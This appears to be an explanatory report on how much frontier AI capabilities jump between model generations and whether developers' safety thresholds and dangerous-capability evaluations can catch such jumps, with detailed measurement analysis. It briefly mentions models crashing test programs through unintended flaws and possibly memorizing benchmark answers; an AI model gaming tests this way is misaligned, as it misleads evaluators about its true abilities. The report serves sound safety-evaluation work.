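# How Far Frontier AI Models Jump Between Generations, and Whether Safety Thresholds Can Absorb the Jumps

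## What a capability jump is and why safety commitments depend on it

A capability jump is the change in a measured ability from one generation of a developer's AI models to the next, especially a change larger than the earlier trend would suggest. The term applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have promised to add safeguards once a model can help with certain severe harms, such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks, and they can keep that promise only if they notice the ability in time.

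Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the ability to guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. It tests model A with questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Model A does worse than working biologists, so the developer places it below the threshold and releases it with ordinary protections. Over the next few months, the developer trains model B with more computing power and a better training method, and model B beats nearly all the specialists on the same questions. The developer now needs software that reliably blocks dangerous requests and much stronger security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy. If both take months to build, model B sits on the company's servers in the meantime. Employees may already be using it, and an intruder who copied the weights could remove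 any restrictions the developer had trained into the model.

The test of model A was sound. If capability had risen in smaller steps, some model between A and B would have scored just under the threshold, and that score would have served as a warning. An overshoot occurs when a model passes a threshold, or the feared capability level that the threshold guards against, before an evaluation detects it.

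### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

The promise in this example takes a standard form called an if-then commitment. As Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or development if it needs time to install them. X is called the "tripwire". For weapons advice, Y requires the developer to deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not even store such a model. It therefore has to pause when it sees signs that the tripwire is near, because a finished model that has crossed it is already in storage.

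Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the future of AI can accept them. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever come pay for little beyond testing. But if a developer postpones expensive safeguards until a test shows they are needed, a large jump in capability may leave it with a model that needs safeguards before they are ready. Developers can reduce this risk by starting early. OpenAI, for example, has committed to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

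A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the concept in 2023. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Legislators have since built on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached.

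*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. The paper's most relevant criticism for capability jumps is that companies often write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as a pause, which makes it hard for an outsider to predict what a company would do if a model far exceeded a threshold.

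Recent proposals would move the safeguards earlier. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Either rule would have forced the developer in the example to prepare for model B before it knew how capable model B was.

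### The named levels

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes OpenAI's two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at High needs security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had not specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

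| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
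| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by generational improvements in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

The definition of the Critical cyber level is the densest of these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it more plainly as a model that, given suitable tools and access, finds previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and works out how to exploit them, without human direction. These definitions may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework.

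Each of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) is a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs them. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away. The third version moved away from this sequence of levels. The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 2026 keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum but lists the capability thresholds directly. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to follow alone.

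Two of those thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The one for non-novel weapons, called CB-1 in the unofficial notes *CB Threat Models*, describes a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, describes a model that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Before Anthropic reworded it in May 2026, CB-2 was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic characterizes the change as a clarification, but anyone who compares two models against CB-2 still has to check which wording applied to each.

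Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. They cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons addresses help to actors with low to medium resources. That is closer to OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, so "Critical" in DeepMind's name does not correspond to OpenAI's Critical.

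### Dangerous-capability evaluations and their timing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as troubleshooting virology work or attacking a network. In the ideal experiment for weapons advice, evaluators would give determined people without expertise a modest budget, basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can have participants do analogous laboratory work on a harmless organism, or have a human expert take the model's place and answer questions over chat to learn which steps most need help. In 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the most common method was a quick test strictly easier than the feared task, such as a set of biology questions.

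A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic reports this problem in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests do not show that the risk is high. A model may also look more able than it is if it memorized similar problems from its training data, or less able if the testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools. OpenAI tries to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

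Automated tests can run often, but the studies used to check them take people and time. Before deployment, OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations on every model its framework covers, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Because these evaluations are proxies, OpenAI checks them with "deep dives", which may include experts trying to elicit dangerous behavior or studies in a physical laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

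Frequent evaluation deadlines can lead to rushed, lower-quality work. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that its first policy required evaluations every three months, and that one round finished three days late while its teams improved their methods for drawing out the model's full ability. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid this. The current policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

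OpenAI schedules tests more by events than by the calendar. Its 2025 framework centers testing on deployments and adds tests during training if forecasts suggest severe risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. These reviews add occasions for testing, but a model keeps changing during training and each test examines one fixed state of it. Whether a schedule is adequate depends on how much capability can rise between two tests.

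A developer can also act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic based one threshold determination, about the automation of AI research, on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. With this approach a developer doesn't have to wait for a test, but it relies on a prediction that outsiders can hardly check.

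### What counts as a generation

Both companies' policies rely on the word "generation". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and Anthropic measures its baseline rate of AI progress over at least three model generations. But the word can refer to a product name, which a marketing department may change after a small improvement or keep through a large one. It can also refer to a training run, a checkpoint (a saved state of a model partway through training), or an internal model that employees use and test well before the public sees it.

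The size of a jump depends on which models are compared. A year of progress may appear as four modest steps if a developer releases four models, but as one large jump if it releases only the last. In this report, a model generation means a developer's new leading model compared with the leading model it replaces. Checkpoints and minor versions don't count as generations, but minor versions still matter for safety. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no additional measures for smaller or fine-tuned copies of a model that OpenAI has already placed below High, but it covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains.

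Dates need similar care. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, 2026, gave a first assessment of the company's model Astra, based on internal tests from the preceding days, when Astra was still unreleased. Dating that generation by its release would put the capability later than when OpenAI first saw it. Such models also pose risks before release, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses the risks of developing and testing them inside the company.

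Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, complicate this further. They are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to work through a long chain of thought before replying. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than the previous approach needed, and that it was therefore releasing better models more often than ever. Its definition of Critical self-improvement gives four weeks as a fifth of the time a generational improvement took in 2024, which implies that one took about 20 weeks. A generation of that length fits inside the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in 2025. Tests before deployment would still catch the new model, but a developer relying on that interval alone could miss a whole generation.

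### Size, spread and readiness

People who discuss capability jumps often treat three questions as one: how large the jump was, how evenly it spread across risk domains, and whether the safeguards were ready.

Measuring the size of a capability jump requires an expectation to compare it against. Developers have time to prepare for a large improvement that the trend predicted, but may not for a smaller one that arrives a year early.

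An average can also hide differences between domains. A model's general ability may advance steadily while its cyberattack ability jumps and its biology ability barely changes, which gives it an uneven, or "jagged", profile. The frameworks set separate thresholds for each domain, so a steady general trend is little reassurance when a model has jumped in the one domain where its developer has built no safeguards.

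Readiness depends on the developer as much as on the model. If the filters and security for High are already running, a large jump into High may cause little trouble, and OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones. A small step can cause a failure if the previous model was just below the threshold and no work on safeguards had begun. Test records can also show a jump that didn't happen. If model A was already over the threshold but its testers failed to draw out its full ability, and model B's testers succeeded, the scores will show a jump between the two.

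## How the size of a jump is measured

Most evidence about capability jumps begins as a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Researchers convert these percentages into other units to compare models tested on different benchmarks or released years apart. The same jump may look enormous or routine depending on the unit.

### Percentage points and odds

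A score cannot rise above 100%, so a model near the top has little room to show improvement. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no such ceiling. The odds are 1 to 1 for a model that gets 50% of the questions right, 3 to 1 at 75%, and 9 to 1 at 90%. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, as does going from 75% to 90%, though the first gain is 25 percentage points and the second is 15. Two more triplings would take the model to about 96% and then to almost 99%.

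The same improvement also produces a smaller gain in percentage points near the bottom of the scale, where this matters more for safety. Suppose a model completes 1% of a set of hacking tasks and the odds triple with each new generation. Its successors complete about 3%, 8%, 21% and 45%. An evaluator tracking percentage points sees little change for two generations and then an apparent breakthrough. On harder tasks, every model scores zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's original GPT and the much more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

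Odds also have a weakness, because they measure success on particular questions rather than the underlying ability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two people who score six and four out of ten on a mathematics test. Their odds differ by a factor of 9/4, but nobody would call one of them 2.25 times better at mathematics. Equal changes in odds may also not be equally dangerous. An attacker with a 3% chance per attempt, who can try a hundred times without penalty, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. For that attacker, the rise from 1% to 3% may matter more than the rise from 75% to 90%.

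### ECI points

The research organization Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which relates the model's capability C (its ECI), the benchmark's difficulty D, and the benchmark's slope α.

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each further ECI point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, e^α, where α measures how sharply the test separates models. The index is in effect a scale of odds, adjusted for each test's difficulty and α.

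Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from whatever scores exist. This lets it compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left release dates and training compute out of the fit, so they did not assume the steady rise in capability that they found over time.

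Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

The same ECI gain can raise scores by very different amounts on two benchmarks. Epoch gives WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, the same difficulty of 145.4. But WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 128.8 and its o1 scores 142.7. For a gain of that size, the formula predicts a rise from 21% to 45% on WeirdML, about double, and from 3% to 36% on ARC-AGI, a twelvefold increase.

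A single number also hides how much a model's abilities vary from task to task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, but they use one for simplicity. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skills, partly because some tests that people find easy are hard for models.

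Epoch AI publishes separate indices for domains such as mathematics. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 160 beside a general score of 155 means that the model does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Because Epoch scales every domain index to match the general one, the indices cannot show that models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

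Lewis's more basic objection is that the formula assumes every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Other curves can fit the scores equally well but would give different distances between models. He accepts that the ranking and the broad picture would stay the same. The assumption therefore matters little for judging whether o1 is better than GPT-4o, but more for judging whether one jump was 20% larger than another.

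### Doublings of the time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time rather than abstract points. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon thus succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

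METR's figures, as reproduced in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put a late version of GPT-4o at about 9 minutes and o1 at about 39 minutes, a little over two doublings. The uncertainty ranges are wide, from 4 to 18 minutes for GPT-4o and from 18 to 84 minutes for o1.

Doublings are a better unit than hours for comparing jumps. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if an hour always represented the same amount of capability, this minor version change would exceed all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. The increase was about 1.3 doublings, which is large but believable. The size of a jump also depends on the required success rate. At 80%, the horizon grew by only about 40% between the same two models, or half a doubling.

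The human time assigned to a task also depends on who is timed. METR found that its own staff completed tasks taken from its codebase about ten times faster than the outside professionals it had hired to set the baseline times. The fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on short tasks. Opus 4.6 failed some of these, and editing the data so that it passes them all reduces its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

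Despite these problems, time horizons and Epoch's capability scores broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that Epoch's score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their formula for converting scores to time horizons gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 46 for o1, close to METR's 9 and 39. This agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on similar kinds of tasks.

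### Months ahead of trend

Points and doublings don't show whether a developer should have expected a jump. To judge that, researchers fit a line to earlier models' scores and calculate how much later the line would have reached the new model's score. They do this by dividing the model's distance above the line by the line's annual rise. A model 5 ECI points above a line that rises 15 points a year is four months ahead of trend. If the line rises only 8 points a year, the same 5 points put the model seven and a half months ahead.

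The result therefore depends on which models the trend line includes. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first shared only with selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) placed it 7 months ahead of trend on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A month earlier, the blog analysis *How good is Mythos?* had put it only 0.75 months ahead, based on the median across a smaller group of cyber tests. Epoch added newer tests of exploit development, on which models still scored far below the maximum and could show larger differences.

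Estimates of the model's general ability also disagree. Anthropic's own version of the ECI puts Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of a trend line based only on Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?* estimated that it was one to two months ahead of the trend for models from all companies. A company's own trend is more useful for judging whether that company was prepared, and the trend across all companies for judging whether AI as a whole sped up.

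### From GPT-4o to o1

The step from GPT-4o to o1 shows how much the baseline matters. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and o1 about seven months later, on December 17. o1 scored 13.9 ECI points higher. The table converts that gain into months of ordinary progress at four rates. Two rates come from Epoch AI's analysis of the best models over time, which found that progress accelerated in April 2024. The other two come from Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

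| Baseline | ECI points a year | Ordinary progress equal to 13.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best models after April 2024 | 15.5 | About 11 months |
| Best models before April 2024 | 8.3 | About 20 months (21 at a rounded rate of 8) |
| Reasoning models | 14.2 | About 12 months |
| Non-reasoning models | 6.4 | About 26 months |

The two estimates of the jump in months do not overlap, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. Epoch's 90% interval for the later rate is 13 to 18 points a year, so the jump equals 9 to 13 months of progress at that rate. The interval for the earlier rate is 6 to 11 points a year, so the jump equals 15 to 28 months.

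Epoch fitted the later rate to data that include this jump, so the rate is a flawed test of how surprising the jump was. A large jump steepens the fitted line, which makes the jump look more normal. The line for reasoning models has the same problem, because o1 is one of the 13 models used to fit it. That line puts o1 only about six weeks ahead of trend, while the line for non-reasoning models puts it almost 16 months ahead and well above the range in which Epoch would have expected the next model to fall.

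For a safety framework, the earlier rate is the fairer baseline, because a developer planning its safeguards in May 2024 could not have known a rate that depended on models it had yet to release. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, it would have expected a model as capable as o1 in early 2026. But a developer planning for the next jump should use the later rate, which reflects more recent progress.

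The size of the jump also depends on which models and dates are compared. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. It scored 135.8, almost halfway between GPT-4o and o1, so anyone who tested it had three months' warning before o1. When o1 came out, it scored only about 6 points higher than the best model then available from any company, OpenAI's smaller o1-mini at 136.6. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o in November 2024, and measuring from that version's date gives a jump of 13.3 points in four weeks.

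The acceleration is in dispute. Lewis suggests that some of it may come from changes in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, emphasizing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. They also separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older benchmarks do. METR's tests have a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones, so its data may not confirm the acceleration independently. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, but it is supported by WeirdML, a single test that did not change and showed no acceleration. The usual explanation is that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of METR's faster trend to February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview.

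### Why many-step tasks exaggerate small gains

A cyberattack may require dozens of steps, and one failure can end it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones in which a full attack takes 32 steps. If the steps are equally hard and independent, and any failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing the attack is p^32, where p is the chance of completing each step.

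| Success per step | Full completion | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | 1% | 6 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |

Full completion doubles between the last two rows, although the per-step rate rises by only about two percentage points. Rounding the per-step rate from 96.3% to 96% lowers full completion to 27%, and rounding it from 98.4% to 98% lowers full completion to 52%. The average number of steps completed rises more evenly, so it gives better early warning than the number of finished attacks.

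Real attacks don't fit these assumptions. A model can often notice a mistake and try again, or find another route into the network, so one failure need not end the attempt. The steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds at 31 of the steps 99.5% of the time but at the remaining one only 5% of the time. It completes the attack in about 4% of attempts. If its successor learns the missing skill and succeeds at that step 70% of the time, completion jumps to about 60%. This jump reflects a real new ability, and the average success rate across all steps would have given little warning of it.

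Failures also tend to cluster, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will lack it on every attempt. Evaluators usually run few attempts. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had previously reached 28 steps in its best attempt. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

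### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes many tasks on which models performed at chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests of smaller models give no warning.

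Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A model that adds two large numbers earns credit only if every digit is right, so its score is roughly its per-digit success rate raised to the power of the number of digits. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became smooth improvements. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

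Later work did not entirely support them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores.

For safety thresholds, whether anyone could have predicted a jump matters more than why it happened. Smooth improvement in an attacker's per-step success rate helps only if evaluators measure it beforehand and know how it translates into completed attacks. In the example with one difficult step, an evaluator would have needed to test that step on its own.

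### What else changes a score

A model's score depends partly on the token budget of the test, which is the amount of text the model may read and write while it works (a token is a word or part of one). Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that larger budgets raise scores by smaller and smaller amounts until they stop helping. Newer models generally keep improving at larger budgets than older ones do. A budget that was large enough for an old model may therefore be too small for a new one and make the jump between them look smaller than it is.

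A larger token budget can also make up for weaker training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while the better-trained models needed about 111,000. Evaluators who compare generations therefore have to decide what to hold equal. In its cyber index, Epoch AI used AISI's attack simulations only where models had 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had stopped improving well before its limit of 10 million. The same number of tokens may still cost more for one model than for another. *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same month as Mythos Preview, was four to five times cheaper per token, so a comparison at equal cost would favor GPT-5.5.

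The number of attempts has a similar effect. Some of the cyber tests in Epoch's index score a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt would score 10% with one attempt and about 81% with 16 independent attempts.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory. The scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources generally came from different harnesses for different models, even on the same benchmark. OpenAI changed its setup for a set of hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI keeps the results from the two setups separate. Suppose a new model scores 60% with a plain harness and 90% with a better one. If its predecessor was tested only with the plain harness, comparing the predecessor's score with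 the 90% would credit the new model with gains that came from the harness. But the 90% is the relevant score for judging danger, because an attacker can use the better harness too.

Sometimes the two scores come from different versions of a model. Some tests of Mythos Preview used an early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Epoch AI attributes some of the public disagreement about the size of the jump to confusion between these versions.

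Flaws in a test can hide a jump or make one appear where there was none. ExploitGym contains 898 software flaws that models try to exploit, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% can yield the required result, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 problems, has a similar limit. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 problems it audited, and from this *How good is Mythos?* estimates that a model could fairly score at most about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which put it ten months ahead of trend on that test after almost a year in which other models had barely improved. However, a score above the fair maximum suggests that it had memorized some of the answers.

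Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success when a model takes a shortcut. CyberGym gives models descriptions of 1,507 known software flaws and asks them to crash each program through the flaw described. Because a model may crash the program through some other flaw, the benchmark counts a crash only if repairing the described flaw prevents it. If any crash counts, leading models succeed at least 95% of the time, according to Anthropic results cited by Epoch AI. Comparing an old score under the strict rule with a new one under the loose rule could therefore show a jump in capability that did not occur.

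### Checking a claimed jump

- Find out exactly which two models, versions and dates the claim compares, and whether any model came between them.
- Convert percentages into odds if either score is near 0% or 100%, and check how high a model could fairly score.
- Look for the trend behind any claim of "months ahead": whose models it includes, and whether the researchers fitted it before or after the jump.
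- Check that both models had the same token budget, harness and number of attempts.
- For a task with many steps, ask how far failed attempts got and whether one difficult step held the older model back.
- Read the uncertainty range and the number of attempts before comparing two central estimates.
- Ask how the evaluators handled shortcuts, memorized answers and broken questions.

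## From GPT-4 to the o-series and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o 14 months later. The step between them was small in the abilities that safety frameworks track. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that METR ran GPT-4o on 86 multi-step tasks in areas such as software, machine learning and cybersecurity and found no significant increase over GPT-4. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. It then changed how it trained its leading models, and in July 2025, 14 months after releasing GPT-4o, it decided to treat a new product as High capability in biology.

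### What reasoning training changed

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. A user could ask GPT-4o to work through a problem step by step, but OpenAI had not trained it specifically for long reasoning.

For o1, OpenAI added reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. It has not published the full method, but the general recipe is well known. The model gets a problem whose answer software can check, such as a mathematics question or a program that must pass a test. It writes many attempts, each with its own chain of thought. Attempts that end in a right answer earn a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those attempts more likely. No person has to write out the ideal reasoning. Over many problems,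 the model becomes more likely to split a task into parts, check its results and drop an approach that isn't working.

o1 also does more computation when it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of work for every token, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much computation as a reply of 100. Later tokens can build on earlier ones, so the model can correct a mistake before it gives its answer.

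Both changes can raise scores without more pretraining, because small gains per step compound over a long problem, as they do in a many-step cyberattack. If a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, its success rate on the whole problem rises from about 35% to 60%, even though it has learned no new facts.

The effect can be large in mathematics. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a difficult exam for American high school students, while o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. In odds, the first gain is about 21-fold and the second less than twofold, so most of o1's lead didn't come from repeated attempts. Because o1 had both new training and longer reasoning, these figures can't be used to separate their effects.

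If this account is right, the gains should be largest on tasks where a computer can check success and the model already has most of the knowledge it needs. Hacking fits that description well, but laboratory biology fits it less well because much of the difficulty lies in physical skill and in obscure facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned them.

### OpenAI's test results

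OpenAI measures hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the model attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI sorts the challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wrote one of OpenAI's main biology tests, which has 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong.

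OpenAI kept using these tests, but it changed the hacking test four times between GPT-4o and GPT-5:

- GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 challenges, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. For o1-preview, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 describes a set of just over a hundred challenges, with 12 attempts and 60 rounds.
- In the December edition, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company updated its method and scored o1-preview again.
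- In early 2025 it repaired faults in fewer than 10% of the challenges, as OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* explains.
- For ChatGPT agent it rebuilt the set with newer and harder challenges. Models score roughly 30% to 50% lower on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card.

Hacking scores in the table are comparable only between rows that name the same version of the test.

| Model | Version of hacking test | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Virology questions | Cyber level | Biology level |
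|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 172 challenges, 10 attempts | 19% | 0% | 1% | 41% | Low | Low |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | About 100 challenges, 12 attempts | 43% | 0% | 7% | – | Low | Medium |
| o1-preview, scored again | Updated method | 50% | 25% | 16% | – | Low | Medium |
| o1 (December 2024) | Updated method | 46% | 13% | 13% | 59% | Low | Medium |
| Deep research (February 2025) | Repaired set | 82% | 55% | 47% | 55% (62% before safety training) | Medium | Medium |
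| o3 (April 2025) | Repaired set | 89% | 68% | 59% | Above 40% | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Rebuilt, harder set | Slightly below o3 | Slightly above o3 | Slightly below o3 | No higher than earlier models | Below High | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Rebuilt, harder set | Similar to o3 | Similar to o3 | Similar to o3 | Harder version of the test | Below High | High, as a precaution |

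The hacking scores for deep research and o3 were measured without web browsing, while the virology scores for deep research were measured with it. The risk levels also changed meaning in April 2025, when OpenAI revised its framework and stopped using Low and Medium. The first release under the new version was o3.

One of the biggest changes in the table comes from a change in testing. o1-preview solved none of the collegiate challenges in September 2024, but 25% when OpenAI scored it again in December. The change of method could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-4o's 0% and o1-preview's 25%, which looks like a jump between models. The choice of checkpoint mattered too. A near-final version of o1-preview had solved 27% of the high school challenges, while the final version solved 43%.

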